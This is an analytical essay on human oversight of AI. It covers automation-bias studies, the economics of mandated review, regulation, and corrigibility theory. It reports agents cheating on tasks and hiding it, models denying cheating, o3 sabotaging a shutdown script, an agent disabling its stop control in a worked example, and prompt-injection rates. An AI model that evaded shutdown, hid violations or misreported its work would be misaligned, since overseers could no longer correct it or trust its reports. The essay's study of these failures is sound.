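Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures compare radiologists' performance with right and wrong AI suggestions, so we can't tell from them how the same people would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the percentages may not carry over to practice. An error rate of 30% is also high. If a real product erred once in 200 scans, radiologists might trust it more and check it less.

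In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, which is encouraging, but that result probably comes from only three people.

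### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who rely on AI for long enough might become worse at doing the job without it, and so worse at noticing what it misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

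Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, and the two groups of patients differed in sex and other ways. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks others probably remain. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when doctors look for growths. Doctors who hurried would find fewer adenomas even if their skill had not changed.

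Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they had neither gained nor lost skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single-centre observational study of 4,712 colonoscopies, also found no decline in performance when doctors worked without AI.

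The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies used different software and counted different growths. Anyone designing an oversight rule can reasonably worry about loss of skill, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that wrong advice misleads people.

### People supervising AI agents

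Experiments with AI agents are newer and smaller. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

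Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks they got wrong. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

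These were single functions that a person could read in a few minutes, and supervising an agent that works for hours is presumably harder. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for studying mostly artificial checking tasks, which leaves researchers knowing little about how people oversee AI at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as the agents run, because reviewing outputs misses errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. That may be right, but people who miss a fault in finished code won't necessarily spot it while watching the agent work.

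### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, journal version 2022), Ben Green concludes from earlier evidence that these policies have two flaws. First, most people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, as the policies require. The second flaw follows from the first. Governments that believe in the safeguard feel safe adopting algorithms they would otherwise question, and vendors and policymakers answer for less of the harm while the overseer takes the blame.

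The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was supposed to be watching the road and bears some blame, but did not design the oversight arrangement. An arrangement that depends on constant attention from someone with almost nothing to do is badly designed.

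Human oversight can have value even when it catches few errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as the correction of bias. A rejected applicant may want to explain her situation to somebody who can understand it. This is a good reason to offer her a human review, but it doesn't answer Green, who criticizes the belief that a human reviewer makes a bad system safe.

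### Ways to make oversight work better

Designers could give overseers a better view of what the AI did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Their new interface listed the requirements of each task and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four answers with the new interface and four with a standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

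Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible cause is that the new interface showed a green tick whenever the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support the idea that a clearer interface is enough to help overseers catch errors.

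Selective escalation would send people fewer cases and give them more time for each. The hypothetical supermarket's recruiters would need 300 hours to look at all 9,000 applications for two minutes each. In the same time, they could spend ten minutes on each of 1,800. If software selected 1,800 applications that contained 80% of the agent's errors, and recruiters caught 60% of those errors, they would catch 48% of all errors. The result depends heavily on how well the software selects applications. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, which scores monitoring software on whether it finds important choices that an agent made without telling the user. A good score would not show whether people make better decisions once they see those choices.

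There is some evidence that training helps overseers catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the increase, because the study had no group without feedback. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals wanted this kind of feedback, along with guidance on when to override.

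People also seem to pay more attention to an AI they have reason to doubt. In an experiment from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. A deployer could create some of the same doubt about a good AI by planting errors, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

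The coding experiment weakly suggests that the effect fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task that failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and a visible failure is not the same as a planted error. If vigilance fades that quickly, a deployer would have to plant errors very often to keep reviewers alert, though occasional ones would still measure how many errors reviewers catch.

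*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report by Gaudeul and colleagues, recommends moving from individual overseers to a wider system that monitors outcomes and lets people justify their overrides. Their experiment also supports checking the AI before institutions put it into use. Removing gender and nationality from the model eliminated the professionals' gender bias, while leaving them to correct the generic model did not. The change didn't remove their nationality bias, and it cut the lending model's accuracy from 92% to 85%.

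### A model of penalties and oversight

A regulator can easily check that a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, but not that the reviewer can spot a bad output. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) asks whether contracts could provide evidence of that ability. In Bauer's model, a seller agrees to pay the customer a penalty if its work fails.

Suppose a firm sells AI-drafted legal opinions and promises that a competent lawyer takes responsibility for each one. A careless rival can make the same promise. The careful firm can distinguish itself by promising customers who prove a failure a payment that the rival could not afford to risk. Customers can prove only some failures, so the payment must exceed their loss. If the job is worth v and a customer can prove a failure with probability θ, the payment must be at least v/θ.

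Bauer sets the chance of proof at θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ), where θ₀ is the basic chance, ξ is how much the AI that produces the work and the checker rely on the same underlying model, and κ is the share of AI errors that models have in common. With θ₀ = 0.6 and ξκ = 0.2, θ is 0.48, and a €100,000 job needs a promised payment of about €208,000.

A court might refuse to enforce a payment that large. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts have rejected payments out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would treat keeping a capable human in reserve as a legitimate interest, but only if such promises could separate careful sellers from careless ones. The promises could do that only if the market expected courts to enforce large payments.

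The enforceable multiple of the loss, m, is therefore a fixed point: if everyone expects courts to enforce that multiple, they do. If sellers have enough capital, m = 1 + λF(m), where λ is the largest multiple of the loss that courts would add to the loss itself, and F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough to separate the sellers. With λ = 3, m stays at 1 if everyone expects courts to enforce only the actual loss, because no seller can then stand out. It stays at 4 if everyone expects courts to enforce four times the loss and that is enough to separate the sellers in every case. A tipping point lies between these two values, and Bauer puts it at 1.77 for England.

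Sellers must also be able to pay. In the model, if insurers withdraw cover for long enough and on a large enough scale, m falls below the tipping point, drops to 1 and stays there even after the insurers return, apart from rare random shifts.

Bauer's results come from a model whose numbers were calibrated rather than estimated from court decisions, and Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the argument depends. The model also assumes that every contract promises the largest payment the courts could allow. A proof checker has verified that part of the mathematics follows from the assumptions, but this does not show that judges behave as the model describes. Bauer discloses running a compliance consultancy.

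Penalties work better when someone has measured the oversight, because the records can serve as proof. If records of the reviewer's performance raised θ₀ from 0.6 to 0.9, the necessary payment would fall from €208,000 to €139,000, which courts would be more likely to enforce and sellers could more easily afford.

### What a rule would have to measure

A rule would have to test the overseer and the AI together to reward systems that are easier to direct. In a hypothetical trial, a supermarket has the same recruiters oversee two recruitment agents. Each agent handles 2,000 applications, and an outside tester plants 100 errors in each agent's decisions.

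| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Reversals still in place a week later | 32 of 40 | 69 of 70 |
| Average time per review | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Agent A takes 133 hours of the recruiters' time and agent B takes 67. Per hour, B yields more than four times as many lasting corrections. If the rule set a minimum for lasting corrections, the supermarket could meet it with far less staff time by using B, and so would have a reason to pay more for B. Reviewers who signed without reading would catch almost nothing and would not meet the minimum.

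Each measure would be easy to misuse on its own. Short reviews may be careless. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment overrode the AI so often that a count of reversals would have made them look vigilant, so the tester should also count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. The choice of planted errors also affects the result. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, and a vendor allowed to choose the errors would pick ones like those in the easiest task.

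Of the three measures, only whether reversals last tests steerability directly. Even then, a vendor could pass without changing the model by locking the applicant database after each correction. To reward steerability in the model itself, the tester would also have to count the agent's blocked attempts to undo corrections.

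## What the rules have in common and whether the demand will last

Regulators wrote their rules on AI in banking, hiring, credit, medicine and transport mostly without reference to each other, and the rules differ widely in what they require and how binding they are.

| Rule | Main requirement | Force | What it acts on | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Law, with fines | Mostly software around the model | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
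| US model-risk guidance | Evidence that estimates are sound | Non-binding | The model's accuracy | Looser since April 2026, and excludes agents |
| OCC framework | Examiners may ask about permissions, approvals and suspension | No expectations for banks | External controls | New in November 2026 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Oversight and testing in proportion to risk | Supervisory expectations | Mostly external controls | New, with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 |
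| US credit notices | Specific and accurate reasons | Law | The choice of model | Same duty, weaker enforcement |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation, and usually human review on request | Law | The choice of model, and staff | Stronger after two court rulings, now under renegotiation |
| UK senior managers' accountability | A named person takes reasonable steps | Law | External controls | Stable |
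| Permits for driverless cars and medical AI | Safe performance within fixed limits | Licence | The whole product, including trained behaviour | More autonomy as evidence builds up |

None of these rules requires a developer to train a model to accept correction. The driverless-car permits depend most on trained behaviour, because regulators judge a car by how it drives and no approval screen can make up for bad driving. Under the other rules, the deployer usually has some freedom to decide how much oversight is enough, and it will weigh the cost of a check against the errors the check prevents.

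### When a human check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an AI system gets a case wrong, L the loss from an error, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Reviewing every case pays for itself when p × L × d > c.

Suppose an error costs a lender $5,000, reviewers catch half of the errors, and a review costs $2. If the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, each review saves $25 on average, so the lender would pay for reviewers even without a rule. If the AI gets 0.02% wrong, each review saves an average of 50 cents. The break-even error rate is 0.08%, or one case in 1,250. Below that rate, the lender will keep its reviewers only if a mandate, liability or its insurance terms give it another reason to.

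With a million cases a year and an error rate of 0.02%, the reviews cost $2 million and prevent $500,000 of losses. The lender would gain $1.5 million a year if the mandate were repealed, and could spend some of that on lobbying for repeal.

Reviewers who almost never see an error may also stop looking for them. If d fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the break-even error rate would rise fivefold to 0.4%, and reviews would cost more than they saved at any error rate below that. A mandate that counts reviews without measuring d makes this worse, because the lender can save money by hurrying its staff.

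The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs the lender $200 in lost profit and the applicant $4,800. At an error rate of 1%, a $2 review saves the lender only $1, so the lender would skip it, even though it saves the lender and applicants $25 combined. This difference is the best economic argument for a mandate. The argument gets weaker as AI improves, because at error rates below 0.08% the review costs more than it saves, even counting the applicant's loss.

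Reviewing selected cases can stay worthwhile for longer than reviewing every case. An AI with an error rate of 0.02% makes 200 mistakes in a million cases. If it can pick out 50,000 doubtful cases that contain half of those mistakes, the error rate among them is 0.2%, and a $2 review saves $5 on average. A lender therefore has a commercial reason to prefer an agent that can identify doubtful cases and hand them to a reviewer.

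### What longer tasks do to the calculation

Agents now take on tasks much longer than a single credit decision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This length, called the time horizon, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

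The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that results on METR's tasks roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of work a person would need. On that assumption, an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about 2.5% of one-hour tasks. If a failure costs $5,000 and a 15-minute review costing $15 catches half the failures, each review prevents about $63 in expected losses. Review breaks even at a failure rate of 0.6%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 115 hours. At the current pace, agents would reach that horizon in seven or eight months.

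The date is very uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move the date by about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, estimates derived from METR's measurements are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observes in its own internal work. That gap would delay the date by a year and a half, or more if performance on real work also improves more slowly, as Naam argues.

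METR's tasks are also mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Deciding whether an applicant's unusual income is reliable may be closer to the tasks that need judgement than to fixing code.

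Longer tasks raise both the loss from a failure (L) and the cost of a review (c). An agent that works for a day can commit a bank to far more than $5,000, and a reviewer needs longer to follow what it did. If the loss from a failure were $100,000, a $15 review that caught half the failures would be worth its cost at failure rates as low as 0.03%. But 15 minutes might no longer be enough to catch half of them.

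A reviewer who looks only briefly at the last step can also miss the problem entirely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose advisory agent reads confidential information about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but the combination breaks the barrier between the two departments. An officer who sees only the request to the trading agent would have no reason to refuse it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that separate software evaluate each proposed action against everything that came before it, and call in a person only when that evaluation justifies it. Their framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. If it worked, it would raise d for long tasks without the expense of having people read every log.

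### What could make the demand last

Liability raises L, so it can keep reviews worthwhile after error rates have fallen. In finance, the regulated firm remains liable even when a vendor supplies the AI, and Burges Salmon notes that firms and vendors still disagree about how to share responsibility. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products put on sale from 9 December 2026, makes software manufacturers directly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property, even if they were not careless. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a refused loan, so it matters more for cars and medical devices than for banks.

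Public distrust of AI may also keep people involved in decisions for a while. Few British adults want AI to make financial decisions for them, so a bank that advertises human review might attract some customers. I don't expect the distrust to last by itself, since passengers got used to driverless taxis within a few years.

Past spending on compliance is a better reason to expect some controls to stay. If the rules were repealed, a bank would probably keep the gateway, audit log and system of agent identities it had already installed, because switching them off would save little. It would probably cut its human reviewers, because it pays their wages every month.

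Other countries may also copy a rule, which gives developers more reason to design for it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, much as the EU requires it for high-risk systems. Even if no other country copies a strict rule, a company may apply it everywhere if separate versions of its product would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The effect should be stronger for trained behaviour than for approval screens, because a vendor can switch on the screens for European customers alone.

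### Colorado's retreat

Colorado shows how quickly a copied rule can disappear. Its 2024 AI Act was closer to the European approach than any other American state law, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, which cites the law firm Skadden. The Act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care and required annual impact assessments. The legislature delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026. Then, on 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

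Legislators introduced a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 1 May, and it passed both chambers in nine days. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, so the original Act never took effect. The new law will cover decisions from 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

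The replacement drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, but companies that build or use such systems must still disclose information and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement also keeps human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

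The duty of care was the important part for AI developers because having to take reasonable care against discrimination gave them some reason to change how their models behaved. Human review does not require any change to the model. The new law also applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision, so a company could keep a reviewer mainly to argue that the tool had no such influence. The company would then have little interest in whether the reviewer caught errors.

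*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the original act was too prescriptive. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) places it alongside the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European agreement in May to postpone the EU AI Act. Governments that copy each other's rules may also follow each other in weakening or delaying them, so a developer can't treat similar laws as independent sources of demand.

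American bank supervisors withdrew SR 11-7 in the same spring, while Singapore and Canada moved the other way. Burges Salmon reports that in the Cambridge survey of 628 organisations, 73% of financial firms and 66% of vendors wanted more regulatory clarity. A company that wants to know which controls are enough is planning to buy some, even if it doesn't want stricter rules.

### Competition from firms with lighter rules

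A required check hurts a company only if its competitors escape the requirement and the cost is large relative to the sale. A lender that earns $300 on a loan won't lose many customers over a $2 review, but it might lose them over a two-day wait. Three minutes of a doctor's time would cost more than the price of a $4 prescription renewal. Competition should therefore remove human approval first from cheap, frequent and urgent tasks.

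Financial technology companies are ahead of banks and insurers in using agents, according to Burges Salmon's account of the Cambridge survey. They face fewer rigid internal controls, but they also have newer systems and better-organised data, so their lead doesn't show how much business banks lose because of regulation. Some rules are hard to escape by moving the work elsewhere. For example, American credit law requires non-bank lenders, as well as banks, to give reasons when they refuse credit. But model-risk guidance doesn't cover non-bank lenders, so a bank that thought validation too expensive could leave some types of lending to them.

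### How large the regulated market is

There is no good figure for how much AI spending is affected by oversight rules. The market researcher IDC forecast in August 2024 that financial services would account for more than 20% of all AI spending between 2024 and 2028. Adding health care, transport and government might bring the regulated sectors' share to about a third, but that is a guess.

Most of this money goes to uses that the rules barely affect. The most mature uses of AI in finance are software development and fraud detection, and UK firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. If spending were proportional to the number of systems and other sectors resembled UK finance, the share would fall from a third of the market to about 2%. Highly material systems probably cost more than average, and if they accounted for 30% of spending, the share would be 10%.

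The range could be wrong in either direction. IDC's forecast is more than two years old and includes hardware, and the UK firms were a small, self-selected group. The estimate also leaves out regulated uses in unregulated industries, such as a supermarket's AI recruitment agent. Even so, oversight rules seem unlikely to affect most of the market today.

A small group of customers can influence a shared model if nobody else minds the change. Suppose customers under these rules bring in 5% of a developer's revenue and would pay 20% more for a model that reliably stops and accepts refusals. Retraining the model would raise revenue by 1%, but that gain would disappear if the other customers would pay about 1.05% less for the new model, even before training costs.

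Of the features that regulated firms demand, obedience to stop commands is more likely to spread to other customers than frequent requests for approval. Most customers would hardly object to a model that stops when told to, but they might well object to one that keeps asking for permission.

### What AI companies sell to regulated customers

The leading developers already have products for these sectors. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 with connections to market data, links from figures to their sources, and a promise not to train on customers' data by default. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 with audit logs, a choice of where to store data, customer-controlled encryption keys, and the contract that American health-privacy law requires. Nearly all of these features are external controls or contract terms. The links to sources help a reviewer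 check an answer, but neither company launched its product with a guarantee about how often the model would obey a stop command.

Both companies train their general models to follow instructions, and they publish the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command in which the company's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The 2025 version also requires the model to work within an agreed scope of autonomy and to stop by a set time unless somebody renews the scope. It forbids the model to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of its own.

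*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat the business deploying it (the "operator") somewhat like a trusted employer. Claude should follow the operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. The constitution gives particularly high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to correct or shut down AI systems.

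These rules apply to unregulated customers too, so regulation can't be the main reason for them. Any business that builds on a model wants its instructions to work, and both companies also have safety reasons. The ranking can also conflict with the law on who is in charge. Article 14 entitles the supermarket's recruiter to override the agent, but the recruiter would normally type as a user, and the vendor's standing instructions have higher priority than a user's. If the vendor has told the agent never to reopen a rejected application, the agent might refuse the recruiter and still be following its developer's rules. To prevent this, the vendor has to explicitly pass its authority on to the recruiter.

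Written rules are also only a target, and a buyer would need to know how often the model breaks them.

### Whether buyers reward agents that cheat less

Figures of this kind have just become easier to find. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A bank would recognise the problem, because the agent completed its task by crossing a limit it should have respected.

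In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a buyer can't rely on the developer's name to predict how often a model will cheat.

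The models' ranking depends on the risk being tested. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, two Google models did best. Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The supermarket, whose agent reads CVs from strangers, might reasonably care more about this test than about cheating.

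A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to others. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated cybersecurity evaluations and found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model at the top of the ranking, made unauthorised attacks more often than older OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI says the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts without them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in an earlier AISI test of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

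Buyers have shown little sign so far of rewarding the better models. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" and help companies judge the risk of deploying a model, but the tracker is only a few days old. OpenAI's models were already the most widely used among the financial firms in the Cambridge survey. But that survey came out in April, before most of the ranked models existed, and firms may have chosen OpenAI for its capability, price or familiarity.

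Buyers' stated priorities are a little more encouraging. Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents. But a gateway and a good log could meet all three requirements. Better evidence of demand for steerable AI would be a tender that sets a maximum cheating rate, or a model that loses regulated customers after a bad score while keeping its other customers.

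### Whether competition favours coherent agents

The market for oversight is relevant to an older argument about whether AI systems that only advise people can compete with systems that act. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the advisory systems will lose. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, and it can also become more capable by choosing its own data, experiments and use of computing time.

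Finance has partly borne this out. Most of the UK firms that answered detailed questions now use agents, but very few give them broad autonomy. The best reply to Branwen is that a buyer can get most of the speed and still keep control by letting an agent act freely within limits and keeping the power to stop it. His argument explains why buyers want systems that act, but not why they would want systems that resist correction. A buyer who relies on an agent's speed may still become reluctant to interrupt it.

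In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a future in which AI development produces many services, each with a limited task, time and budget. People can combine these services to do anything a single general agent could do. Singapore's SAFR design fits this picture quite well, because an agent that pays suppliers up to S$50,000 is a limited service, whatever else its model could do.

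Critics reply that every handover between bounded services loses information and time, which gives buyers a reason to merge them. AI development has also favoured large general models over collections of narrow ones, and the payment agent probably runs on a model that can also write software and negotiate contracts. The permissions around the model limit the service to payments, and a bank can widen them in an afternoon.

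In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, developers copy the successful ones, and competitive pressure determines which succeed. He expected companies to hand over more and more decisions to systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deception, because companies that held back would lose to competitors.

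Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development resembles the domestication of animals more than evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as farmers bred docile cattle. Regulated buyers, such as banks, make this kind of choice. But a farmer can see which bull is aggressive, while a bank may not be able to tell an agent that never breaks its limits from one that hides its violations well. The bank selects for whatever it measures. I find the domestication argument convincing where tests are good, which is another reason it matters whether the rules require them.

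Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. As AI replaces human work, that dependence weakens, and people could lose influence even if no AI system ever disobeyed. A bank's AI agents might follow every instruction from its managers while other people had less and less influence on what the bank did.

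One reply is that people with obedient AI would also be better able to protect themselves. They could use it to understand what was happening, organise, and demand laws that kept institutions accountable. Oversight rules are an example of such laws, and they preserve some human jobs with real authority. But this reply assumes that governments will keep making and enforcing the rules as they come to depend less on people. Steerable AI would help the people entitled to steer it, who don't usually include rejected loan applicants.

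### A coherent system that accepts correction

A coherent system can be controllable, though these arguments sometimes assume it will resist control. A loan agent that consistently aimed to carry out the bank's current instructions would stop when an officer told it to, because stopping would be part of its goal. An erratic agent might be harder to steer, since it could follow an instruction one day and not the next.

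The difficulty comes when an agent values finishing its task more than being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) analyses this problem. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for closing a file and none if an officer stops it first, and the chance of a stop is 20%. If the agent leaves the stop control alone, it expects 8 points. If it can disable the control for a 1-point penalty, it expects 9, so it disables the control.

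The developer could give the agent points for being stopped. With 12 points, the agent would do better by provoking the officer into stopping it. With exactly 10, it would have no reason to interfere either way. But it would also have no reason to give up even a tenth of a point to repair a broken control, because it would expect 10 points whether the control worked or not. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that not only tolerates shutdown but also avoids manipulating its overseers, repairs safety measures or reports that they have failed, and makes sure that any new agents it creates accept correction too. They did not find a design that met all of these conditions.

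Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when that means giving up some reward. The more weight an agent gives to distant rewards, the more reward it will give up to do so. This is a worrying result for buyers who want agents to handle longer tasks.

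Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has no preference between being stopped sooner and being stopped later, but still prefers good work to bad work in whatever time it has. If an agent merely scored both outcomes equally, a small bonus for one would make the agent prefer it. The agent Thornley describes would still have no preference, so it wouldn't give anything up to delay or hasten a stop.

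An agent like this can't rank every pair of outcomes, which breaks one of the standard mathematical conditions for coherence. It can still pursue consistent goals in the ordinary sense, so making an agent steerable may reduce its formal coherence without making it less useful. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to behave roughly this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), but those agents moved around small grids and were far simpler than an agent that handles loans.

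The theory does not show that today's language models have such preferences. But Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems, occasionally even when instructed to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, and developers have had time to train against the behaviour.

Testers should press a legally required stop button when the agent has nearly finished a valuable task and could easily delay the stop, not only when it is idle. They should also check that the command reaches any others the agent has delegated work to. Cutting off the agent's passwords is a sensible backup, but a bank that relies on this alone learns nothing about whether the agent would try to avoid being stopped. An auditor can also easily test whether the agent would report a broken stop control, by disconnecting the control without telling the agent.
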